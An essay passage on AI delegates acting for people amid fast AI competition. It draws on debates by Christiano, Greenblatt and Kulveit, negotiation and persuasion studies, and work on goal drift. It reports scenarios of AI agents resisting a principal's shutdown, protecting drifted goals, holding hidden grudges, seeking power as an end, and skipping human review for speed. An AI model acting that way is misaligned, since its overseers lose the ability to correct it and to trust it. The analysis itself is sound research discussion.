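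The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagrees. In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)* (2025), he proposes giving every human an aligned and competitive AI representative that would advise them and pursue their interests under their direction. People could then invest their savings as well as anyone else. Their representatives would warn them when shareholders were losing control of a company or voters were losing control of a democracy. The representatives would also tell people when they seemed to be making a mistake by their own standards, though anyone could switch this advice off. Greenblatt believes the problem would be "mostly resolved" if such representatives helped people use the power they currently have.

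To make this possible, he wants laws or norms that oblige AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, so that firms can compete to offer the model most loyal to its user. He wrote the post in about an hour and a half and presents it as quick guesses. He also says it is unclear whether good representatives would arrive before people had lost much of their power.

On this last point, one commenter argued that while AI is still weak, people with money, skill and time get more out of it than everyone else, so the groups most at risk lose ground even if they have representatives. By the time AI is so good that its user's skill no longer matters, the commenter argued, those groups have already lost. Another commenter thought this treated "the powers that be" as a single bloc, when companies, parties and agencies compete and need allies. That seems right, but their need for allies helps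 only people who have something to offer.

The first commenter also asked what a representative could do for a labourer whom robots have replaced and who has nothing to bargain with. Strategy-stealing wouldn't help, because it preserves shares and the labourer starts with almost nothing. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that humans would still earn significant income from capital after wages end, but that this income would go only to the small fraction who own capital. Humanity's total share could therefore hold steady while most people's shares fell. A vote is the main asset that everyone holds equally. A delegate can help its principal cast that vote well, but can't invest it to gain more votes.

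### Where copying fails

Christiano lists eleven ways his assumption could fail. He thinks the most important is a failure of alignment. If every smart AI wanted to make paperclips, building one would be a good strategy only for someone who wanted paperclips. But some of the other failures would apply even if people's delegates were perfectly aligned, and speed makes several of them worse.

Christiano calls value drift the most obvious way that strategy-stealing has failed in history. A sixteenth-century noble with very particular wishes for the future had no good way to act on them, because each generation replaced the values of the one before. Christiano worries about this much less than about AI, partly because his own values exist only because earlier generations gave way, so he is willing to give way in turn. He also thinks there is a good chance that machines will make most decisions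 within sixty years, which would make the handover between generations optional. Among digital minds at *s* = 1,000, though, a generation of thirty subjective years lasts eleven calendar days, and five centuries pass in six months. If their values changed as quickly in subjective time as human values have, the householder could be in the noble's position within six months, and she would have less reason than Christiano to regard the newcomers as her heirs.

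People are also at a disadvantage because they have bodies to protect. An AI that cares only about paperclips can threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems that people depend on, and its opponents cannot threaten it in the same way. Christiano notes that machines depend on complicated infrastructure too, so they could turn out to be more vulnerable than people. A more serious problem is that an AI told to "do what this human wants" needs the human alive to find out what that is. He considers putting people in cold storage and reviving them later, which he thinks would be workable but would make most people very unhappy. Someone could also leave the principal alive and manipulate what she wants, and fast delegates would have a lot of time to work out how.

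People who will run risks that others refuse gain an advantage. Christiano doubts that this matters much where the risk is extinction, because a group that wanted to kill everyone could do it far more easily than a careless one could by accident. Finnveden points out that small groups have less reason to contribute to common safety. A group with 1% of the world's resources keeps the whole gain from its own shortcut and bears about 1% of the loss if things go wrong. Recklessness can also be as ordinary as signing agreements without letting any human read them, and in a fast council, a member that does this will get first choice of deals.

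Coordination could help either side. In Taylor's argument, the majority keeps its share without coordinating, but Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, noted that humans with 99% of resources could do better by jointly shutting down the unaligned systems. However, groups unite more easily around simple goals than around the mixed wishes of several billion people. Christiano expects groups with different preferences to reach efficient agreements eventually, since otherwise some change would make everyone better off. Dai replied that this amounts to assuming coordination is easy.

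It is hard to say whether fast and clever delegates would make coordination easier. *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI* treats this as the central empirical question, and gives the example of local governments in an arms race, each with its own superhuman diplomat. The diplomats might negotiate an end to the race, or they might compete to commit themselves first. Less sophisticated diplomats might refuse any complicated power-sharing deal for fear of losing out in the long run. David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, is pessimistic. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he argues that ordinary competition leads to a race to the bottom even if your personal AI is perfectly aligned with you.

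Christiano's last item is that people want things other than influence. The householder wants a warm house and evenings with her friends, and she will spend resources on them that a rival would reinvest. Christiano suggests counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. On that view, an AI that cares more about the long term gets a one-time advantage, after which strategy-stealing works as before. Dai called this too glib, because if people would wish, after more thought, that they had cared more about the long term, even a one-time loss could take away much of what they would have valued.

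### A delegate that respects her mistakes

Dai's main objection is that human principals make all kinds of mistakes, and an AI that respects its principal's current judgement will respect the mistakes as well. It will therefore do worse than an AI that works out its principal's real goals and plans for them with all its ability, and worse than an unaligned AI with its own goals. People often fail to understand subtle strategies, so those who most need to steal a strategy may forbid their delegates to use it.

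In the water deal, for example, an obedient delegate turns down the offer if the householder wrongly believes that water charges have nothing to do with her heating. Dai compares the problem to playing chess against a superhuman AI. The player may see that the other side is taking better positions, but can only respond by handing every move to an AI that plays simply to win.

Christiano replied that he had in mind instructions like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it," rather than "start a car company, I hear those are profitable." The first leaves the planning to the AI, which can then plan as well as any rival, while the second already fixes the plan. He also said that he meant preferences on reflection. If the user and the AI both understand that rivals are gathering more useful resources, then the user would, on reflection, want the AI to gather them too.

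Under this reply the delegate could take the water deal if its principal would approve it on reflection. But Dai noted that if an AI believes, rightly or wrongly, that its principal would on reflection want it to keep running, it may resist her actual attempt to switch it off. Christiano accepted that "remaining in control" must itself mean what the principal would count as control after reflection. He added that, for robustness, people may want to make AIs obey correction in all cases, even where they would not prefer it on reflection.

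That addition matters because enforced obedience brings back some of the competitive disadvantage that the reply was meant to remove. The alternative depends on the delegate's estimate of what she would think, and such estimates by the models Fulay and colleagues tested shifted towards the models' own opinions. Christiano's reply makes competitive delegation coherent, but there is little evidence that a principal could safely rely on it with present models.

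### Two teams

In the online discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a critic of Greenblatt's view offered a simple model of the conflict between control and competition. Two teams of humans and AIs compete for a week, and the team with more power at the end survives. Team A's humans ask their AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B's humans ask for the same, but only if they are sure to stay in charge. The critic predicts that team A survives, with its humans no longer in power. Part of the reasoning is that, when an AI can simulate a meeting in seconds, an organisation destroys itself by waiting hours or weeks for its humans to reach a considered decision.

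Greenblatt objected that rivals do not usually fight until only one is left, so he thought it better to ask how much power B loses relative to A, and whether the loss happens once or continues. He also changed B's instruction so that its humans ask to be as powerful as possible on average, without demanding certainty. If alignment is solved, B's AI can then pursue power exactly as A's does, and B's disadvantage almost disappears. The AI defers to the humans only on what to do with the resources in the long run, and spends a tiny fraction of them on keeping the humans alive.

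Greenblatt then worked out a version in which alignment is not solved. Two AI companies compete, and B is equally likely to be anywhere from three months behind A to three months ahead. B stops for a month to work on safety, which has a 50% chance of succeeding. B now wins only if it started more than a month ahead, which has a probability of 2/6. Its humans therefore end up in control with probability 2/6 × 1/2 = 1/6, compared with 1/2 if B could be sure of alignment without pausing. Greenblatt sees this threefold reduction as a one-time loss.

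The critic expects that people will have to keep checking whether AIs can be trusted. Even if an AI is aligned, people need good evidence before they can responsibly trust it. The critic thinks gathering that evidence will continue to take a lot of work, so teams that skip the checking will stay faster than teams that do it. Because of this, the two sides could agree about nearly everything else and still disagree about the outcome.

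Greenblatt has another reason for optimism that does not depend on cooperation. Shareholders, board members and politicians want to keep their power, and with honest AI advice they will see which arrangements would take it away and vote against those arrangements. He doubts that people in charge of an organisation would align its AI to an abstract mission and give up control over it, since that would plainly disempower them.

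Participants on the other side answered that leaders have less freedom than this suggests. A chief executive or prime minister often serves the institution in return for a share of its power, and one who insists on slower decisions may lose the job to someone who does not. Greenblatt's argument fits owners best, because a founder with a controlling stake can decide to keep it. The householder has one vote among many thousands, so her self-interest has very little effect on how the council works. Greenblatt claims only that some humans would keep most of the power and could cheaply provide for everyone else. He says a typical person should not find this reassuring.

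### What waiting costs

Whether the cost recurs matters so much because growth compounds. The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose that the careful side, whose delegates wait for their humans, starts with 99% of all resources, and the other side starts with 1%. The other side's resources grow at a continuous rate g per year. Care costs the first side a fraction c of its growth, so it grows at g(1 − c). After t years the careful side has

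99 · e^(−gct)

times as much as the other. The two draw level when this equals 1, that is, after ln(99)/(gc) years, and ln(99) is about 4.6.

| Fraction of growth lost, c | Years until level at g = 1 | Time until level at g = 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 | 2 months |
| 0.1 | 46 | 11 months |
| 0.01 | 460 | 9 years |
| 0.001 | 4,600 | 92 years |

At g = 1, resources double about every eight months, far faster than in any economy in history. At g = 50 they double every five days, as if everything that produced that growth, including factories and building sites, ran fifty times faster. Slower steps would limit real growth well before it reached that rate. Energy also limits how far the table applies. At c = 0.1 the sides draw level only after the faster one has doubled 66 times. If energy use grew in step with resources, the two sides together would be using the Sun's entire output, about twenty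 trillion times what humanity uses now, well before then. At that point the careful side would still hold about 77% if it had begun with nearly everything, but only about 4% if it had begun with 50%.

If the careful side instead stops growing for a single month and then resumes at the full rate, its share falls from 99% to 98.9% at g = 1. At g = 50 its share falls to about 61%, and it would lose its majority after a pause of 34 days. Greenblatt is right to distinguish a one-time loss from a recurring one, but when growth is fast enough, even a one-month delay greatly reduces the careful side's share.

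The size of c depends partly on how people supervise their delegates. If the householder's delegate stops all work for one hour every calendar week while she reviews it, c is about 0.006, whatever the delegate's speed. If she wants an hour of review for every year the delegate lives through, then at *s* = 1,000 it must stop after every 8.8 calendar hours, and c is about 0.1. It would be much smaller if the delegate kept working during reviews and held back only the decisions she needed to make. Gathering flexible influence allows this, because the delegate can keep investing while she decides how to use that influence.

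Her spending matters as well. If she lives on half of what her assets earn and her rival reinvests everything, c is 0.5, and no improvement in supervision will make up for it. In the discussion of the two teams, Greenblatt pointed out that feeding all of humanity costs about 1% of the world's output, and that this share would fall as output grew. Another participant answered that letting people live as comfortably as they do today would take something closer to all of today's output. Greenblatt's argument holds if people's needs stay roughly fixed, because a fixed cost becomes an ever smaller share of a growing economy. It fails if people expect their standard of living to rise with their wealth, as they generally have so far.

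The careful side could also slow its rival down. A rule that no vote may close before the affected humans have had a morning to read the proposal would slow every council member equally, so relative to other members, c would be zero. The households have enough votes to pass such a rule if their delegates vote together, but they would need to pass it while they still did. The rule would not bind a rival that could do its business outside the council.

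## What happens when others have stronger or more numerous delegates?

People can keep their share of influence by copying their rivals' strategies only if their delegates are about as good as their rivals'. Computation costs money, and the company that owns the region's power stations has far more money than the householder. It could rent a larger model, run it faster and run many copies at once. If her delegate runs at *s* = 1,000 and the company's at 10,000, the night of the vote lasts eleven months for hers and nine years for the company's. The council could limit how fast anyone speaks in its sessions, but it would struggle to limit how much a lobbyist thinks between them.

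### States and companies get delegates too

Kulveit (2025), in *Individual AI representatives don't solve Gradual Disempowerement*, asks readers to imagine a world where humans hold 60% of the agency, corporations 20% and states 20%. If every person then gets a loyal AI, humans seem to gain, but corporations and states will want AI too. Kulveit thinks it would be strange to expect AIs aligned with individuals but none aligned with the AI companies or the US government. He expects delegates of very unequal strength, perhaps with a minimum for every citizen and much more for anyone who pays for computation.

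Representation is already unequal, since anyone who sues a large company will probably face a better legal team. Kulveit's main claim is that AI would make this inequality worse. Both sides now think with human brains, so another human can sometimes outwit even the best lawyer in the country. When machines do the thinking, that limit disappears, and a cheap model has to face the strongest model available, running for as long as the company will pay.

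Companies also gain more from the move than people do. A brain is good at running one person, but a company spreads its thinking over many employees and loses information between them. It can avoid much of this loss by thinking with AI. Kulveit bets that uploading Google would be easier than uploading a person.

Suppose the law limited every delegate to the same strength, so that companies could have more delegates but not stronger ones. Kulveit thinks individuals would still lose influence, because a company's delegates all work for one principal and can share everything they know. The delegates of 10,000 households work for 10,000 principals with different wishes, and each household would prefer that the others pay to oppose the company. People's combined influence could therefore shrink even as their assistants improved.

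He concludes that people also need something like a state that is aligned with empowering its citizens and has institutions designed to protect their agency. He still wants people to have personal delegates, because he thinks the world would be worse if only companies and states had them.

Kulveit presents the claim about brains and machines as a bet. He says nobody has a good theory of how differences in cognitive power affect the bargains people can reach, and that his research group cut back its experiments on the question for lack of money. The theory of coordination has a similar gap. In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note that existing models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat artificial agents as independent, although agents that belong to one company may act together.

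His argument holds only if extra computation keeps producing better results. If a dispute depends on one clear clause in a contract, a competent delegate may do as well as a brilliant one. A council that passes hundreds of connected rules offers far more places to look for an advantage, so the householder has more to fear there than in a simple sale.

### Who would pay for the delegates, and who would train them?

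Greenblatt's post *The best approaches for mitigating “the intelligence curse” (or gradual disempowerment)* proposes a representative for everyone. One critic argued that this plan needs a central system to train loyal models and pay to run them for people who no longer earn anything. The critic expected powerful groups to take over such a system because it would be the largest threat to them. A government could make the seemingly reasonable demand that every delegate be loyal to the law first, and then rewrite the law.

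Human lawyers have to obey the law and still sue governments, so delegates bound by the law might do the same. Their ability to protect people would depend on whether they could oppose a change in the law before it took effect. The cost of delegates may be harder to deal with. A subsidy that buys each citizen a fixed amount of computation protects them only until rivals buy more, so the state would have to keep raising the subsidy or limit how much computation rivals could use.

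The commenter who had pointed out that powerful groups compete replied that some would try to corrupt the scheme and others would try to protect it. The commenter added that middlemen would probably take a cut, as they tend to with political spending. Competition of this kind would make a complete takeover less likely, but the people with the fewest resources might still not get a good delegate.

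Greenblatt proposes requiring AI companies to let outsiders retrain their models, which he calls *mandatory interoperability*. Retraining can change a model much more deeply than instructions can, including its aims. Independent inspectors would check that the access was genuine, or companies would give their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to secure third parties that would provide the access. Greenblatt compares this to rules that separate telephone networks from the services sold over them, and to Chromium, the shared code underneath several web browsers. He would keep restrictions against misuse such as building biological weapons, but he would not let AI companies regain control through their terms of service.

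One commenter objected that AI companies have power because of their profits and because they have more advanced models than the public, and that access to retraining changes neither. Another answered that competition among firms selling retrained models could push prices down and would let people safely use models that were too dangerous to publish openly. Greenblatt wants companies to release new models more often, which would reduce their head start. Interoperability seems a good answer to the worry about loyalty, but a loyal delegate can still be much weaker than the delegates it negotiates with.

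A delegate also needs permission to take part. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that online platforms block or slow down AI agents, often secretly, even when a user has authorised the agent. Amazon, WhatsApp and the *New York Times* restrict automated access in their terms of service. A US court has issued a preliminary injunction in Amazon's lawsuit against the AI company Perplexity, and Pattison and colleagues see a standard forming that requires an agent to have the platform's authorisation as well as the user's. They propose a strong presumption that people may do through an agent whatever they are entitled to do themselves. Without such a rule, a powerful institution could admit its own delegates and treat the householder's as a malicious bot.

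### What happens when unequal agents bargain

Researchers have begun to measure how much a better agent helps, though mostly in buying and selling. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine language models negotiate with one another over the prices of real products, including electronics, cars and houses. Both agents had the retail price, but only the seller had an estimate of the wholesale cost. The study compared three weak models with a strong one, DeepSeek-R1, on 39 negotiations that every pairing had completed.

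Weak sellers facing the strong buyer earned 9.5% less on average than the strong seller did, and the worst earned 14% less. Weak buyers paid about 2% more. When the strong model was on both sides, the buyer got only about 6% off the retail price, so the two weakest buyers, who got about 3% off, lost about half the discount. Weak agents also broke their instructions. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest of the three, accepted prices above its user's budget in about 12% of cases.

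These agents represented no real people, so the experiment couldn't show whether anyone would notice a bad deal. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, its model Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents then ran a marketplace for a week and could not consult the people they represented. Anthropic ran four versions in parallel. In two, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of being represented by Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest model. People exchanged goods only in one of the all-Opus versions, where the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

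In the mixed markets, where some people were represented by Opus and others by Haiku, people with Opus completed about two more deals each. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, on goods with an average price of about $20. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus sold it and $38 when Haiku did.

Afterwards the participants rated how fair their deals were, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and deals made by Haiku averaged 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which was which, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's, a difference that chance could explain.

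Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. The evidence for this is weaker than for the price gap. A sample of only 28 people could easily be too small to reveal a modest ability to tell the difference, and an average near the middle of the fairness scale can hide deals that were unfair in opposite directions. The participants were also volunteers from one company, trading with colleagues for small sums. Still, the conclusion is plausible, because someone who sells a bike for $38 doesn't find out that another agent would have sold it for $65. The householder would be even less able to notice, because she has no list of the rules a better delegate could have won for her.

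A later and much larger study complicates the idea that the better model wins. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations among nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. A buyer who knew the likely demand for a product bargained over quantity and payment with a seller who did not. More capable models produced more total gain. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

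How the two sides split the gain depended more on which company made the model than on how capable the model was. When a model bargained against itself, the buyer took on average 40% of the gain with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen models. Qwen's most capable model was the worst seller against other companies' best models, keeping 27% of the gain. A stronger model did help within one family. Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 as the buyer, against the same seller, raised the buyer's share from 35.2% to 37.9%.

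These results give some support to guaranteeing every citizen a delegate of some minimum capability. Even a mid-range delegate avoided nearly all the ruinous contracts, and above that level the gains from a stronger model were smaller and less predictable. But all the agents received the payoff formulas in advance and had only one contract to settle, so the more capable ones had little chance to find opportunities their opponents had missed.

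Instructions may also help a weaker side, although the studies disagree. In Project Deal, telling an agent to bargain hard had no clear effect on prices. Anthropic notes that this is in tension with work by Imas, Lee and Misra, who found that people's prompting strategies did affect the results. In Liang and Xu's experiments, the division depended most on how patient each agent was, which both sides knew from their instructions. A principal can choose how patient to make her delegate. The householder, who will be asleep, could honestly tell hers that a few more months of bargaining would do her no harm. But the company can give the same instruction, and a rival might not believe hers.

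Current agents also make surprisingly little use of what they know. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, found that agents accurately worked out what the other side wanted but did not reliably get better deals as a result, and that opening offers largely determined the final agreements. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), the agent with more information usually got the smaller share of the gain. When only the seller was informed, Claude Opus 4.7's buyers captured a share 41 percentage points larger than the sellers'. A company that knows far more about the grid than the householder does could not yet count on its agents to exploit that advantage. This may not last, because AI developers have good reason to fix these failures of strategy.

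### Going round the delegate

A company that can't out-bargain the householder's delegate can try to persuade the householder instead. If it convinces her that homes with heat pumps should lose power first, her loyal delegate will vote for that rule, and all its skill will then serve the company. The company gets what it wants whether or not she still counts as the author of that vote. Relatedly, Kulveit says that economic remedies for disempowerment ignore where human preferences come from.

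The best evidence on how well this might work comes from *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI systems with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 people. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation that typically lasted about 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change with that of people who had chatted about something neutral. The human experts had strong incentives to persuade, with prizes of up to £1,000.

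| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, in points | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The elite debaters, who included four world champions, had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research. The coaching let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Among people who began by opposing a proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

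In the fourth experiment, participants could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from speed. It wrote about 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters wrote about 54 words in a minute and a half. When the AI had to match the debaters' length and pace, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero. The number of checkable claims per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12, and across all the groups this number strongly predicted how far people's views moved.

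Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants were barely more likely to feel that their partner had made things up when a larger share of its claims was false. The householder's delegate could help her by checking what she was told or by arguing the other side at the same speed. Nobody in these experiments had a delegate, so they don't show how much protection one would give. A legal limit on the speed of persuasion would remove the AI's advantage in a single conversation. But even at human speed the AI was as persuasive as a coached champion, and a company could run enough copies to talk to every voter in the region on the same evening.

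Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had become too small to detect. After about four and a half months, there was no detectable effect on a new decision about donating. This suggests that changing someone's views for good would take repeated conversations. That could reassure people whose representatives act slowly, but at *s* = 1,000, ten months of fading is more than 800 years of a delegate's work. An opponent would only have to convince the householder on the evening she wrote her mandate. By the time she returned to her old view, other members would have made years of agreements based on the new one. A waiting period before a changed mandate took effect would help, if she set it in advance.

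The experiments only tested volunteers who were willing to chat with a stranger for a quarter of an hour. The canvassers might do better on a doorstep, and most people ignore strangers who message them about electricity policy. The householder's own delegate would not face this obstacle. She already trusts it, talks to it often and relies on it to explain what the council is doing, so it is better placed than anyone to change her mind. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that AI suppliers could influence debates by deciding which positions their models will argue for, even if everyone had equal access to those models. This is another reason to let outsiders retrain the models.

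Opponents could also try to persuade the delegate. A commenter on Greenblatt's post imagined being represented by GPT-4 while the government ran tens of thousands of copies of the stronger model o4, and expected GPT-4 to end up convinced of whatever the government wanted.

### One delegate each, or one for many?

Suppose that 100,000 households each spend £20 a year on computation for their delegates, and a company spends £2 million on its own. The totals are equal, but each household's delegate has a much smaller budget than the company's, and most would spend it reading the same proposed rule and coming to similar conclusions. If the households shared a delegate, for example through a consumer association or a union, they could match the company.

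Sharing a delegate would also reduce the coordination problem that Kulveit describes, because the members would have agreed in advance to act together. A shared delegate could also give people something to bargain with after their labour has lost its value, since a company has little reason to make concessions for one vote but some reason to make them for 40,000. Pattison and colleagues expect agents to help users find shared grievances and organise complaints or leave a service together.

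Sharing a delegate would also make bad representation easier to notice. No participant in Project Deal could see the price gap from their own deals, but Anthropic found it by comparing many people's results. An association with 100,000 members could do the same, and could afford to hire someone to check its delegate's work.

Today's models might also be better at representing a group than an individual, since digital twins matched a group's average answer better than they told its members apart. But a shared delegate serves people with unusual needs less well. If the association represents all households and most heat with gas, its delegate may well accept the rule that homes with heat pumps lose power first. An association of heat pump owners would fight the rule, but with less money and fewer votes. The householder's outcome would depend heavily on which group she joined before knowing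 what the council would discuss.

Sharing a delegate also means that one successful deception or one flaw in its training would harm every member at once. Separate delegates reduce this risk only if they differ from one another. If 100,000 households each rent the same model from the same company, their delegates share its flaws, and the households get none of the benefits of acting together.

Giving everyone a delegate that cares only about its own principal also has risks. One commenter on Greenblatt's post said that 2% to 4% of humans are sociopaths and that their delegates would represent their wishes too. The commenter predicted coordination problems severe enough to cause wars, unless people could reach agreement at least as well as they do now.

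The two arrangements can work together. Each person could keep a modest personal delegate to help decide what the association should ask for, watch the shared delegate, and advise its principal to leave if she was getting a bad deal. The association would do the resource-intensive bargaining with outsiders. The personal delegates would still need to be roughly equal, or the richest members would control the association.

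A state is the largest group of this kind, and it has powers that an association lacks. It can tax companies to pay for citizens' delegates, limit how much computation a lobbyist uses, and require interoperability. This is a strong reason to agree with Kulveit that personal delegates need a state that is on the citizens' side. But his proposal and Greenblatt's depend on each other. Greenblatt wants representatives partly so that voters will notice when they are losing control of their government, and Kulveit wants voters to keep that control so that their representatives are strong enough to matter. Citizens would most easily secure both while the state still depends on their work and taxes.

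## Would an AI delegate stay faithful through centuries of its own time?

Suppose the householder gets a good delegate, one that knows her well, can represent her effectively against the power company's delegate, and at first tries to do what she wants. At *s* = 1,000, it lives through two and a half centuries between her quarterly electricity bills. In that time it can make bargains, change its methods and get used to the company of other digital minds. *Drift* is any change in the delegate's goals, or in its reading of the mandate, that she has not endorsed. Drift is a separate problem from the errors a delegate makes on its first day, because those need not grow.

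Human history gives little reason to expect a delegate to stay faithful for centuries. The pharaoh Akhenaten tried to end the worship of every Egyptian god except Aten, but the old religion gradually returned after his death. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) mention him in *AGI and Lock-in* as a ruler who wanted lasting influence and could not secure it. They argue that past regimes fell because foreigners invaded, leaders died, new technology favoured new values, or the soldiers and officials who kept a ruler in power turned on him, and that AI could remove most of these causes. A society run by AI systems that shared its founders' goals would have no disloyal officials and no need to replace each generation with the next. They conclude that such institutions could pursue a wide variety of aims for at least millions of years.

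### Why its goals might never change

The easy part of keeping an AI delegate faithful is preserving its data, because computers can copy files exactly and extra copies protect against damage. If random faults corrupt one stored bit in a thousand, a majority vote among three copies gives the wrong bit about three times in a million, and a vote among five copies about once in a hundred million. Repetition also protects thinking, since a machine can run each step on several pieces of hardware and pass on the most common result. For a calculation of *w* steps, the total work grows only in proportion to *w*·log(*w*). Finnveden and colleagues point out that people could also store a whole mind instead of a text. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about technologies they never imagined, because writing preserved too little of what they thought, but people could put new questions to a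 saved mind for as long as they kept it.

A delegate would also have a motive to stay the same. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems will tend to protect their own goals unless someone explicitly counteracts this tendency. An agent judges every plan by its current goals, and a future self with different goals would serve those badly. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), which summarizes the argument, he imagines a book-loving agent that a malicious arsonist persuades to burn books. The agent has good reason to guard against such persuasion in advance. Nick Bostrom later named the tendency to protect one's goals *goal-content integrity*.

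If the delegate's goal is to do what the householder wants, this argument implies that it would use its intelligence to stay loyal to her. It would refuse upgrades that might alter its loyalty, keep careful notes about her and be wary of members who seemed likely to persuade it to change its goal.

Omohundro allows a few exceptions, most of them contrived. One, which he credits to Shulman, matters a good deal in politics. An agent can deter others by making itself want revenge, even costly revenge, and letting them see that it does. A delegate might do this to stop any bloc from moving homes with heat pumps up the queue. The threat could work for centuries of the delegate's time, but the householder would have a representative that really held grudges. She might not learn of them until it acted on one.

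The argument also assumes an agent that knows its goals and can see a change to them coming. Omohundro expects advanced systems to become like this because inconsistent preferences waste resources. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and pay for every trip. But a thousand small adjustments, each of them sensible, would not look like a threat to the agent's goals. And a delegate that has already drifted has the same reason to protect its new goals, even from the people it represents.

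### Frozen or learning

She could insist that the delegate always restart from a *snapshot*, or saved state, of its first evening. This would keep drift from accumulating, but it would also keep the delegate from learning. After a week of human time it would be 19 years out of date, and after a year, a thousand. It would be entirely loyal but would usually lose, because it wouldn't know which blocs had split, what the current legal terms meant or which members broke their promises, and a rival could convince it of almost anything.

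A delegate that learns has to change something in itself. Finnveden and colleagues explain that error correction guarantees only that a computer stores and runs a program correctly, so it doesn't prevent unwelcome changes that result from the program working as it should. Whether learning changes a system's goals depends largely on where they are stored. A system that keeps its goals in a separate file can learn indefinitely without changing that file. Human values seem to consist of many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought, which new experience can shift. Today's language models are more like people in this respect, since the same weights store both a model's knowledge and its behavioral tendencies.

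A compromise would be to wake a fresh copy for each hard decision and tell it only what it needs to know. The copy has had no time to drift, but somebody has to brief it, and after a few centuries the best-informed candidate is the experienced delegate whose loyalty is in question. Finnveden and colleagues suggest briefing several copies in different ways and having some advise on how to brief the others. They acknowledge that an institution cannot constantly reset all its systems and still act competently. They also discuss the drastic option of forbidding philosophical inquiry or halting technological progress, so that the institution never has to apply its old values to new questions. Given these options, they think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal source of drift it wanted to.

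The estimate applies to an institution that can use slow and wasteful safeguards because it has already shut out its competitors. The householder's delegate is one member among many. It cannot stop the others from inventing things, and they keep bargaining while it tests itself. The estimate therefore gives her much less reassurance than it would give a world government.

She may not want her delegate to stay perfectly fixed. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (Goertzel, 2024) considers "metagoals", goals about how a system's other goals may change. As the title indicates, the aim can be either to keep those goals stable or to let them evolve at a moderate pace. Someone who looks after another person's affairs for decades usually comes to understand that person better, and she would want her delegate to do the same. Such growth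 isn't drift if she endorses it, but she can only endorse changes she hears about.

### How experience changes a delegate

A language model can attend to a limited amount of text at once, so an agent that works for a long time has to shorten its record, and later shorten the shortened version. It can keep the mandate word for word, but it is more likely to lose other things that the person it represents said, such as her remark that she would never agree to anything that hurt the couple next door. If each rewriting has one chance in a thousand of dropping that remark, and the delegate rewrites its notes every week of its own time, the remark has about a 0.5% chance of surviving a century. The delegate could prevent this by storing the remark permanently, but only if it knew in advance which remarks would matter.

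What an agent adds to its memory can do as much harm as what it loses. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) examines agents that improve themselves by storing lessons from earlier tasks. It tested one agent on requests for harmful code, both without memory and with its accumulated strategies available, and found that accumulated experience could weaken an agent's safety behaviour. In one of the paper's tests, no model behaved unsafely without memory. In a simulated service job, the change could also come abruptly after particular incidents, whereas agents that retrained themselves got worse gradually.

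*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists four routes for such changes: an agent's parameters, memory, tools and workflow. None of them requires an attacker. The benchmark *SEABench* (2026) compares an agent before and after a series of self-updates, focusing on harm from ordinary adaptation. Such harm can arise when an agent pursues success on its current task or generalises too broadly from a user's feedback. If the householder once praises her delegate for a cheap deal, it may conclude that she likes cheap deals, and making a few hundred of them would reinforce the habit.

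A delegate that spends a very long time gathering flexible influence for its principal to use later may also come to treat a means, such as money or power, as a permanent goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, call this danger *intrinsification*. They looked for early signs of it in a simulated stock market.

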